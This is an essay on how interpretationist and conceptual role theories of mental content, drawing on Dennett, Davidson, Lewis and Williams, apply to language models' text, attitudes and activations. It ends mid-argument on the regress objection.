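# Interpretationism, conceptual role semantics and the content of a language model's states

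## What it means for a state to have content of its own

Interpretationism and conceptual role semantics are theories in the philosophy of mind and language of why a thinker believes one thing rather than another, or why a thought is about one thing rather than another. Interpretationists look at a creature's behaviour as a whole and ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of it. Conceptual role theorists look at the role a particular state plays in reasoning and action. Philosophers developed both theories with people in mind, but have recently applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How well the theories apply to these models depends on the older question of whether a thing can be about something when nobody else takes it to be.

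### Aboutness, content and attitudes

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives a mixed set of examples. A name is about its bearer, a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend, the lines on a street map are about streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The word has no special connection with intending to do something, since an intention is just one of many states that are about something. "Zeus" counts as an example even though Zeus doesn't exist, because the name at least purports to name someone.

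The content of a state or sentence is what it represents as being so. A belief's content can be thought of as the condition under which the belief is true. Two phrases can apply to the same things and still differ in content. The animals with hearts happen to be the animals with kidneys, but a person can believe that some fossil creature had a heart without believing that it had a kidney, and one can describe circumstances in which only the first belief would be true. A theory of content is an account of the facts that determine what a state represents. For example, it should explain what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not about sheep, which is the opening question in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

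Believing, wanting, hoping and intending that something is the case are propositional attitudes. Each combines a type of attitude with a content, which English usually expresses with a "that"-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. She might instead hope or fear that he is one, and the content would stay the same. Her belief is about Jospin even if she has never seen him, which is a little puzzling because the belief is a state of Ava, while Jospin may be far away.

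Attitudes belong to whole thinkers, but scientists also ascribe content to states of a thinker's parts, which philosophers call subpersonal states. For example, neurons in V1, a visual area of the brain, respond to edges in a scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, follow common practice in saying that these neurons represent edges and sometimes misrepresent them. But nobody would say that a neuron believes there is an edge. The philosopher Andy Clark, in a reply to Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, similarly argues that a neuron in another visual area, V4, does not think, though it may well be a working part of a monkey that does.

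### Derived and underived content

Suppose a walker pencils a line on an envelope to show a friend the way to a reservoir. The line represents the footpath only because the walker drew it for that purpose and her friend will read it that way. If they agreed to treat the line as a stream, it would represent the stream instead. A pencil rolling around in a rucksack could leave an identical mark that represented nothing. The line's content is derived, which means that the line has it only because someone who already has contentful states uses or interprets the line that way.

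The walker herself believes that the path bears left after the chapel, though she may never tell anyone. No one has agreed what any state of her brain stands for, and her friend could not turn her belief about the path into a belief about a stream by announcing that it was one. Her belief is still about the path, it guides where she walks, and it is false if the path bears right. Content that doesn't depend on anyone's use or interpretation is underived. Other writers call it "original", "intrinsic" or "non-derived".

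Philosophers have worked out in some detail how words might derive their content from minds. Speaks describes a two-step proposal that goes back to Paul Grice. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief she intends her audience to form by recognising that intention. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, and sometimes communicate without intentions of this kind. Speaks nonetheless finds wide, though far from universal, agreement that the content of language derives in some way from the content of minds.

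The definition of underived content allows things other than brains to have it, including machines. Vold and Schlimm (2019), in *Extended mathematical cognition*, argue that some newly introduced mathematical symbols have it, even though they are marks on paper, because mathematicians work with them before anyone understands what they stand for. That is a minority position, but the definition does not rule it out. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, reject the distinction between derived and underived content altogether.

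### Learned from others, and still one's own

The word "derived" can mislead, because a state may come from other people's words without depending on other people's interpretation. Suppose a pupil reads in a textbook that Paris is the capital of France, and believes it. She has the belief only because someone wrote the sentence. But she would keep it even if every copy of the book were destroyed, and nobody has to interpret her belief for it to be about Paris.

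Adams and Aizawa defend this separation with a harder case. A person reasoning about sets imagines two overlapping circles. When such circles are drawn on paper, the overlap stands by convention for the members that the sets share. Adams and Aizawa argue that this convention is at most part of the history of the mental image, and that what constitutes the image's content is a different matter, so that content need not be conventional too. Similarly, they argue, no one would have mental images of cars if no one had invented the car, but this is no reason to think that such images have derived content.

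Causal inheritance is the shaping of one thing by other people's meaningful states, whether or not the resulting content is derived. Both the pupil's belief and a photocopy are shaped this way, but the belief is her own, while the photocopy's content is derived. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography that comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning copier. They argue that the name on the resulting sheet still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make the copy. They call such meaning "derivative" and stipulate that only things with beliefs, desires and intentions produce text with "basic" meaning. Their term therefore combines a claim about causal history with a claim about what can be an original source, and the pupil's case is a reason to separate the two.

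Names make history and constitution harder to separate than Adams and Aizawa suggest. Lederman and Mahowald adopt a view, held by many philosophers since the 1970s, that a person today can refer to Shakespeare partly because a causal chain links her to him through her teachers and their teachers. If so, that history helps determine whom her thought is about, though it doesn't follow that the thought's content depends on anyone interpreting it. But a theorist who wants to count the thought as underived must either describe the chain without appealing to what the earlier speakers had in mind, or explain those speakers' thoughts first.

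### What a theory of underived content may not assume

That demand is one instance of a general condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière put it this way: a theory of content has to identify natural relations between inner states and things in the world, and those relations must not themselves involve states that already have meaning. In schematic form, the theorist offers a statement such as

*s* has the content that *p* if and only if *s* stands in relation *R* to *p*,

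and *R* must be a relation that could hold even if nothing yet had any content. Suppose *R* includes the clause "someone takes *s* to mean that *p*". Then the theorist has explained the content of *s* by means of the content of the other person's state, and the same question arises about that state. As an account of the pencilled line this is perfectly good. As an account of the walker's belief it either goes round in a circle or never ends.

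The condition allows a state's causes to have content. The pupil's belief can come from a meaningful textbook, as long as the theorist doesn't cite the textbook's meaning as what makes the belief about Paris. Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes, summed up the aim behind the condition by saying that if aboutness is real, "it must really be something else". Not all philosophers expect a theory to achieve this. Some conclude that facts about content, like phlogiston and witches, don't exist, and others that content is real but has no analysis.

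Those who do expect success fall into several groups. Causal-informational theorists hold that a state is about what it carries information about, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. Teleological theorists add that selection or learning has given the state a function, so a V1 neuron that fires with no edge in view has made an error. Structural theorists think a set of states represents a domain by sharing its structure, as the distances between crosses on the walker's envelope might match the distances between villages. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Conceptual role theorists hold that a state's content consists, wholly or in part, in its connections to inputs, to other states and to action.

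The candidate theories of original content that Speaks lists, including those based on causes, biological functions, isomorphism and functional role, all concern what gives content to an *internal representation*. Interpretationists instead start from the whole system and its behaviour, and may have little to say about any state inside it. The non-circularity condition also looks especially hard for them to meet, since interpreters have beliefs of their own. Conceptual role theorists do start from internal states, but their view is not the leading one of subpersonal content either. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, philosophers of cognitive science have largely settled on causal-informational and historical relations as the main ingredients of such content.

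### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes it as a neural network fitted to predict text in context, typically the next word from the words before it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then recomputes these vectors in a series of layers.

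Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains why the layers matter. At the outset the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. A component called an attention head then computes a new vector for each token as a weighted sum:

new vector for token *i* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *V* *xⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is the current vector for token *j*, *V* is a learned matrix, and the weight *aᵢⱼ* is token *j*'s share of the result. To get the weights, the head multiplies the vectors for *i* and *j* by two other learned matrices, takes the dot product of the two resulting vectors as a measure of their similarity, and rescales these dot products so that the weights for token *i* add up to one. In a model that predicts the next token, only token *i* and the tokens before it contribute. Each layer has many such heads, followed by further processing.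 By the later layers, the vector for "bank" in "the river bank" differs a good deal from the one in "the savings bank". An activation is the vector that the model computes at a particular layer and position.

The first and longest stage of training uses hundreds of billions of words or more of ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable in that context. The procedure compares tokens only with tokens, not with things like rivers or Paris. But people wrote most of the text, and much of it is about such things, so causal inheritance is present from the start. To produce text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, a program uses them to pick one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

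Developers usually train the model further after that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people assess the model's outputs, and the developers use their assessments to adjust the parameters towards the kind of output people approved of. Coelho Mollo and Millière base much of their case for underived content in some models on this stage.

Many models also use tools. The model produces text in an agreed format, and a surrounding program treats it as a command and adds the result to the model's input. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that looking something up in a database leads only from words to further representations, whose meaning still needs explaining. But other tools can return a thermometer reading or the result of running code the model has just written. With these tools, the model's input depends on how things are now as well as on what people once wrote, and its output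 can change things outside the conversation.

### Three things that might have content

The text that a model produces is the most obvious candidate for content. Text can have content even if its producer has no mind. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish a speaker's referring to something from an inscription's referring to it, and a photocopier produces inscriptions that refer. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's text has content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that the designers' intentions can make up for the model's lack of them. Grindrod thinks that even if a model lacks mental content, it does not follow that its outputs are meaningless, because a speaker or a machine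 can draw on a language that already exists.

A different question is whether there are any attitudes behind the text and, if so, whose they are. If a user asks a chatbot to play a Victorian lighthouse keeper, it may produce a worried paragraph about the oil running low. A reader can ascribe the worry to the keeper, as readers do with characters in novels, without ascribing it to the system that generated the paragraph. The polite assistant that most users meet might also be a character. So "the model believes that *p*" could be a claim about the system or about a character it presents, and evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other.

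A single activation, such as the vector at "bank" in a middle layer, is the model's closest counterpart to activity in V1. Like the neuron in Clark's remark, an activation might represent a river bank without believing anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly limit their claims to internal states and outputs, and take no position on whether models understand language or have minds.

Adams and Aizawa doubt that convention could settle what a brain state means, partly because nobody can pick out the right state to give it a meaning. This reason doesn't apply to a language model, because its developers can inspect and alter every number in it. They could assign meanings to its activations, as Terry Winograd did for the words in SHRDLU, a program he wrote in 1968 to follow instructions about toy blocks. The word "block" stood for certain virtual objects because he programmed it that way.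 But in ordinary training, nobody decides what an activation stands for. If such an activation has content, something other than a programmer's decision must account for it.

Some of the three candidates could have content of their own even if the others do not. A model's text might get all of its content from people while some of its activations have content that comes from no one. A system might also count as a believer even if no single activation in it is about anything. According to interpretationism or conceptual role semantics, can the text, the attitudes of the system or its character, or a single activation have underived content?

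## Interpretationism: attitudes as what the best interpretation assigns

According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of it would assign. Its attitudes therefore depend on which facts an interpretation has to fit and what makes one interpretation better than another. The best-known account of these standards is Daniel Dennett's, which he developed from how people ordinarily predict what something will do next.

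### Predicting a chess program in three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that each part will work as designed, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its goals, given its information.

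Suppose Anna is playing chess against a program and offers a knight as bait. If the program takes it, she will give check, the program will have to move its king, and she will then take a rook. Will the program take the knight?

From the physical stance, Anna would trace the electrical activity in the machine from the moment she enters her move until a reply appears on the screen. This would succeed in principle, but it would take a hopeless amount of work. It is the only one of the three methods she could use to predict what will happen if she spills coffee into the machine.

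To use the design stance, Anna needs to have read the program. Suppose it examines every sequence of play four turns deep, counts a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, and picks the move that leaves it best off against her best replies. If it takes the knight, Anna gives check, its king moves, and she takes its rook. That sequence is four turns long, so the program scores the capture at 3 − 5 = −2. A quiet move elsewhere scores 0, so Anna predicts that the program will leave the knight alone. She doesn't need to know anything about the chips it runs on.

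If she has never seen the program's code, she can still take the intentional stance. She assumes that the program wants to win and has information about the whole board, and that a sensible player would notice the threat to the rook. So she predicts that it won't take the knight, and she gets this same answer in a few seconds.

The answers would differ if the programmer had limited the search to two turns. The program would then score the capture at +3 and make it, despite the trap. Anna would predict this correctly from the design stance but not from the intentional stance, where she assumes that the program is well designed. Similarly, her design-stance prediction would fail if the machine broke down. Each step away from the physics saves work but adds an assumption that may be false. In 1971 Dennett already thought that the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers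 to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

### Working out what a system ought to believe

In his lecture *True Believers* (1981, reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987), Dennett described the intentional strategy. One first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, one predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

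Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a lecture room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers there, but hardly anyone cares, so under this rule we don't ascribe a belief about it to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which Dennett thinks will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man in a bar who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next stool may rightly believe that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

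The interpreter starts by attributing desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a good means to these. Speech allows much more specific desires, such as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then lowers this estimate of its rationality as it makes mistakes.

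So far the strategy is only a method of prediction, but Dennett also claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being a system whose behaviour the method reliably predicts. To believe that *p* is to be such a system and to be assigned the belief that *p* by the "best (most predictive) interpretation".

One worry is that anything would then count as a believer. Dennett illustrates it with the lectern he is speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that this interpretation gives us no new predictive power, since we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its attitudes to match. Lederman and Mahowald turn this reply into a test with three criteria. A hypothesis about a system's attitudes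 explains its behaviour well if it does well enough overall on accuracy, power (making predictions in a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances) and tractability (how easily one can derive the predictions). The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use but has no power, because nobody can say independently when the apple has this desire. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee is less accurate than atomic physics, but we can use it, and it leads to further predictions, such as that she will not want another cup after her fourth.

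Thermostats are harder to count as believers, but Dennett includes them as a limiting case. A thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But very little about the device makes these beliefs about heat, since an engineer could use the same mechanism to control the water level in a tank. Dennett imagines gradually adding a camera that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other settings, and there is more reason to say that its states are about heat and about this room in particular. He sees no point in this process at which real belief begins.

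### When a pattern is real

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking particles, and so never need to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If people count as believers only because humans find the intentional stance handy, then from the Martians' point of view there are no believers on Earth.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and the market would have carried on in much the same way after any of them. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a pattern in the world. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, repeats her husband's message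 that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the human did it without those calculations.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what makes such a pattern real, using a much simpler example. He had a computer print pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produced five black bars. The computer also corrupted a share of the dots at random. With 1% noise the bars were almost perfect, and with 50% they had vanished.

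Listing the dots of any such picture one at a time takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition, on which a series is random if no description shorter than the full list would reproduce it. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if a more efficient description than the full list exists, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

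To put rough numbers on this, suppose the rule for the bars takes 40 bits to state. With 1% noise, nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to name any one of 900 positions, so the rule and a list of corrections together take 40 + 9 × 10 = 130 bits, far fewer than 900. With 10% noise the same method takes 940 bits and saves nothing, but only because a list of positions is a wasteful code. If each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, the best possible code for the corrections needs on average about

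900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Noise | Bits for corrections | Rule plus corrections | Dots predicted correctly by the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 113 | 99% |
| 10% | 422 | 462 | 90% |
| 25% | 730 | 770 | 75% |
| 33% | 823 | 863 | 67% |
| 50% | 900 | 940 | 50% |

Even at 33% noise, the description is slightly shorter than the full list, so the bars are still a real pattern. At 50% noise, the description is longer than the list, and the rule predicts no better than chance. Dennett accepts that no pattern remains at 50%, although the same program produced the picture.

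The last column of the table is closest to what people do when they interpret each other. They rarely want to reproduce every detail of someone's behaviour, so they use the rule and accept the errors. How much error to accept is partly a practical question. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both make money, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

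He also gives an example in which the physics is completely known. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is on or off, and a single rule fixes its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. One could build a chess-playing computer in this grid from some ten trillion cells. An observer could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule. But an observer who realised that the array was playing chess could predict White's next move by working out the best one in her head. She would run a small risk of error, because the program might play badly or stray debris might drift in and break the machine.

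### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Another line of interpretationism grew out of W. V. Quine's question of how a linguist could translate a wholly unfamiliar language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked instead what someone could know that would let her understand a speaker if she did not already know what his words meant or what he believed.

The difficulty is that the speaker's willingness to call a sentence true depends on both. Suppose he agrees to "tiva" whenever it is raining around him. Perhaps "tiva" means that it is raining, and he believes that it is. But perhaps it means that the sun is shining, and he is always wrong about the weather. His agreement fits either story. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to prefer meanings that make the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. She can then work out his beliefs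 and his meanings together, much as one can find two unknowns after adding a second equation. Her results about meaning take the form of statements such as

"Tiva", spoken by *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

Charity applies to everything the speaker says taken together. The interpreter may have to ascribe a mistake to him in one place to avoid ascribing many more elsewhere.

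David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* explains that Lewis turned Davidson's question about evidence into one about determination: given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what settles his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words? Lewis also relies on charity, which for him means that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had had his evidence and training. Karl's attitudes should also give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis prefers to settle the attitudes first and use them to work out what Karl's words mean. He can therefore allow that an animal without language has beliefs, while Davidson holds that only speakers do.

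Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) is a recent version of the same project. Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that best makes sense of an agent's dispositions to act, given what she has experienced. He emphasises that this takes more than finding attitudes consistent with her actions. If a woman picks up her umbrella under a dark sky, her action is consistent with believing that umbrellas attract dragons and wanting a dragon to eat her, but nothing in her experience supports the belief, and the desire is unreasonable. Williams therefore requires the interpretation to attribute beliefs that her evidence supports and desires for what there is reason to want. He uses interpretation to explain the contents of beliefs and desires, but its data include the contents of perceptions and intentions, which he first explains by appeal to biological functions.

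Interpretationist theories differ in how much they need an actual interpreter. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* cites Kathrin Glüer's reading of Davidson, on which the evidence that fixes meaning must be available to an ordinary interpreter, because people use meaning to communicate. Lewis and Williams don't limit the evidence in this way, and the paper supports their view with the example of bees. Bees see ultraviolet, and it would be absurd to deny this just because human eyes cannot. An interpreter could use optics to overcome the limits of her eyes, but once she may use optics, there seems to be no principled reason to exclude any other facts.

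### A common schema

All these versions fit one schema:

*S* believes that *p* if and only if the interpretation that best meets constraints *C*, given facts *F*, assigns *S* the belief that *p*.

The same goes for desires and intentions. Where the authors differ is in what they put in for *F* and *C*.

| Author | Facts *F* | Constraints *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The system's behaviour, its surroundings, its history of exposure to them, and its needs or purpose | It has the beliefs and desires that it ought to have, and ascribing them predicts its behaviour |
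| Davidson | Which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances | The speaker is mostly right and consistent, and one theory gives truth conditions for his whole language |
| Lewis | All the physical facts about the subject | The subject believes and wants what we would in his place, and has good reasons for his behaviour |
| Williams | Dispositions to act and the course of experience, with the contents of perceptions and intentions already in place | The subject believes what the evidence supports and wants what there is reason to want |
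| Lederman and Mahowald | The system's behaviour | The hypothesis is accurate, powerful and tractable enough |

Lewis later added a preference for interpretations on which thoughts are about natural properties, such as those physicists discover, because he thought too many interpretations would otherwise be equally good.

The schema refers to "the" best interpretation, but there may be more than one. Davidson thought this was harmless because rival interpretations of a speaker would differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do. Dennett thinks that they might lead to different predictions. He imagines two interpreters who agree about most of a woman's beliefs and desires but make some different predictions, including about whether she will kill herself. Each has a good record overall and dismisses the failures as noise. If neither record is better,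 Dennett holds, there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. A cautious interpretationist could then say that *S* definitely believes only what all the interpretations tied for best assign.

### The program that wanted its queen out early

Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) includes a review of a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that to have a belief is to have a sentence-like representation in the head that plays the right part in one's thinking. Dennett counters with a complaint he heard from the designer of a chess program, that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing at any level of the program encoded that the queen should come out early. The tendency was a by-product of everything else the program did.

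This could happen in a program that rates positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares, but from h5 it could reach thirteen. Queen moves like this therefore tend to score well in the opening. The scoring rule treats all pieces alike and contains nothing about openings, so a programmer searching the code would find no instruction to bring the queen out early.

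An interpretationist can still take the designer's remark as literally true. Ascribing this belief to the program makes its play easier to predict, and on Dennett's theory, having the belief consists in being predictable in this way, provided that the ascription is part of the best overall interpretation. The belief belongs to the program as a whole, and no line of code, stored sentence or particular state of the machine needs to have the same content.

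In *True Believers*, Dennett separates the claim that people's behaviour shows a real pattern of beliefs and desires from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He considered the evidence for the pattern in behaviour overwhelming. He also expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis about the brain to prove correct, mainly because no one had thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with an almost unlimited range of situations. On his view, though, people would still have beliefs if that hypothesis turned out to be false.

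In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses the dots again to show how one of the two claims can be true without the other. He had made his original pictures by printing perfect bars and adding noise. For a new set, he started with smooth concentrations of dots that had no edges, then repeatedly placed a narrow window at random on the picture and gave every dot in it the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, though no step in the process contained a rule for bars. Someone who sees only the finished picture may have no reason to care which process made it, and can use the same description for both. Dennett suggests that ordinary talk of beliefs may be similar. What goes on in the brain may be much less clear-cut than a sentence, and may look precise only because people have to express it in separate words.

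### Instrumentalism and behaviourism

Critics have often called Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning that he treats beliefs as convenient fictions for making predictions. His early wording encouraged this reading. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it, and that it made no difference whether one called the things one ascribed beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, complains that much of what Dennett writes sounds as if people could apply any concepts they liked to an animal without justification. He thinks Dennett needs to argue instead that talk of thoughts and wants groups together behaviour that a chemist would see as unrelated, such as everything an animal does because it wants food and thinks it will get some.

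Dennett gave a similar defence in 1981. He conceded that his earlier presentation had sometimes suggested that a thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and he rejected that view. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. He later compared folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, with a nautical chart. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast correctly. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

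Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Engineers often refer to a plank's centre of gravity and can be right or wrong about where it is, even though it is not a piece of the plank that could be cut out. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks beliefs deserve it because they help us describe real patterns in behaviour. He calls this mild realism, though at the end of *Real Patterns* he leaves the choice of label to others. Millhouse (2021) still finds it unclear how far the account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test, on which a physical system has a given pattern to the extent that a short computer program could faithfully translate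 the system's states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations in which the pattern comes mostly from the translation rather than from the system.

The charge of behaviourism is partly a misunderstanding. Behaviourists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to predict behaviour from stimuli and past rewards, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett argued in 1971 that this couldn't be done. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had linked a stimulus to a set of bodily movements, the mouse would stop after four steps and poke the empty air. A behaviourist might reply that the training links the stimulus to an effect in the world, however it is brought about. But then a man trained to press the button under the longer of two lines should be immune to the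 Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. He wouldn't be, because he goes by which line he believes is longer. Beliefs also have no characteristic behaviour of their own. Someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella or run outside to enjoy the rain, depending on what they want, so an interpreter has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

The charge is fairer in another respect. If *F* contains only a system's behaviour and its dealings with its surroundings, two systems that match in these ways have the same attitudes, however different they are inside. Dennett replies that rich behaviour severely restricts what could be inside. Making a system recognise ten per cent more words may increase its complexity by orders of magnitude, and crude methods soon become unworkable. But this shows only that certain mechanisms are impractical, and critics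 can still ask about an imaginary one, such as Ned Block's "Blockhead", which looks up every reply in a vast table. The schema does not force interpretationists to ignore a system's internal workings. Lewis includes all the physical facts about the subject in *F*, so he can take those workings into account while denying that each belief needs a matching internal item.

If Dennett's reply to the charge of instrumentalism is right, a system's attitudes also differ in an important way from the walker's pencilled line, whose content is derived. The chess program would count as believing that its queen should come out early even if no one had ever played against it, because an opponent who ascribed that belief would still predict its moves better. Its belief would then depend on how well an interpretation would work, not on whether anyone has made one, provided that interpretationists can explain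 what makes an interpretation work without assuming an interpreter whose own thoughts already have content.

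## Whether interpretation presupposes content

According to interpretationists, having a belief is a matter of what the best interpretation assigns. Kriegel, in *Interpretation* (2010), argues that any such explanation leads to a regress or a circle. One can set out an argument of this kind in four steps:

1. A thinker's states have their content because an interpreter assigns it to them.
2. Interpreting someone is itself a matter of having states with content, such as the judgement that he believes it is raining.
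3. So the interpreter's judgement has its content only because another interpreter assigns it, and so on without end, or else nothing explains its content.
4. So interpretationists can explain derived content at most.

Suppose Ben looks at the sky and picks up an umbrella, and Anna judges that he believes it will rain. By step 1, Ben's belief is about rain because of Anna's judgement. But her judgement is also about rain, so someone else, Carol, must interpret Anna. Adding more people doesn't help. If everyone in a queue needs money from the person behind her to pay her debts, nobody gets paid unless someone has money from another source. The same problem arises if the interpreters form a circle, with Ben interpreting Carol.

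Step 2 is hard to deny, since a machine that printed "he believes it will rain" at random wouldn't be interpreting anyone. Step 1 is more doubtful, because interpretationists mean different things by "an interpreter". They may mean an actual person, or an idealised person who would make certain judgements if she existed. Or they may think an interpretation is an abstract assignment of contents, which exists whether or not anyone makes it.

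### An actual interpreter

If content requires an actual interpreter, the regress argument succeeds as it stands. The walker who believes that her path bears left would have no such belief whenever nobody was interpreting her. There could also never have been a first thinker, because she would have needed an earlier thinker to interpret her.

Dennett's wording in 1971 suggested this view, but he later rejected it. Robert Williams thinks it would be bizarre metaphysics to appeal to an interpreter's own projects and beliefs. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes his complaint that each person's beliefs would then exist only relative to someone else's perspective, which consists partly of further beliefs, resulting in a "morass of circularities". Another problem is that a human interpreter who sorted the world by human concerns would misdescribe what a lion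 is doing. The correct interpretation of the lion is surely the one that fits the lion's concerns.

Tadeusz Zawidzki has defended Dennett against the charge of circularity. He describes believers as systems whose behaviour has a kind of pattern that human beings naturally learn to detect in each other. This looks circular, because only believers detect patterns. But Zawidzki points out that the detector's behaviour also has a pattern of this kind, which other detectors could find. This is a good reply if the pattern exists whether or not anyone detects it. We could then mention human interpreters just to indicate which pattern we mean, much as we can identify ultraviolet as the light that bees see and people don't, although it existed before bees. But on this reading, no one's beliefs depend on an actual interpreter.

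Davidson accepts the dependence. Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes a 1992 paper in which Davidson asks what makes a child's word "table" a word for tables. The chain of causes behind the child's utterance includes the table, the light coming from it and the stimulation of the child's eyes. Davidson argues that nothing about a single creature could settle which of these it is responding to. But if a second person responds to both the table and the child, their two causal chains meet at the table, and this common cause is what the word is about. Davidson thinks that without the second person there would be no fact about what the child means, and he stresses that his point isn't about how to find out what the child means.

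Davidson can therefore answer the regress argument by denying that either person's thoughts come first. People acquire thoughts together, by interpreting each other. But this makes a solitary thinker impossible. Byrne calls the conclusion extraordinary, and points out that if nobody ever overheard him saying "chair", there would be no fact about what he used the word to refer to. Davidson can't reply that an interpreter would have understood the speaker if she had been there, because his argument was meant to show that the other person has to be real.

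It is also unclear how much the triangle explains. Suppose we describe the two creatures' responses without using any notion of content, as movements and noises that a table causes. Then the account isn't circular, but it doesn't settle whether the responses are about the table, since a lamp that lights the table is also a common cause of both. Davidson himself says such a triangle is necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. Suppose instead that we describe the responses as interpretations. Then each creature already has thoughts about the other, and we have a ring of interpreters again. Davidson might not mind, since he didn't think anyone could define meaning in terms of behaviour. But then he hasn't explained how content could arise where there was none.

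### An ideal interpreter

An interpretationist can avoid some of these difficulties by appealing to what an interpreter would judge if there were one. Byrne's version of the view comes to this:

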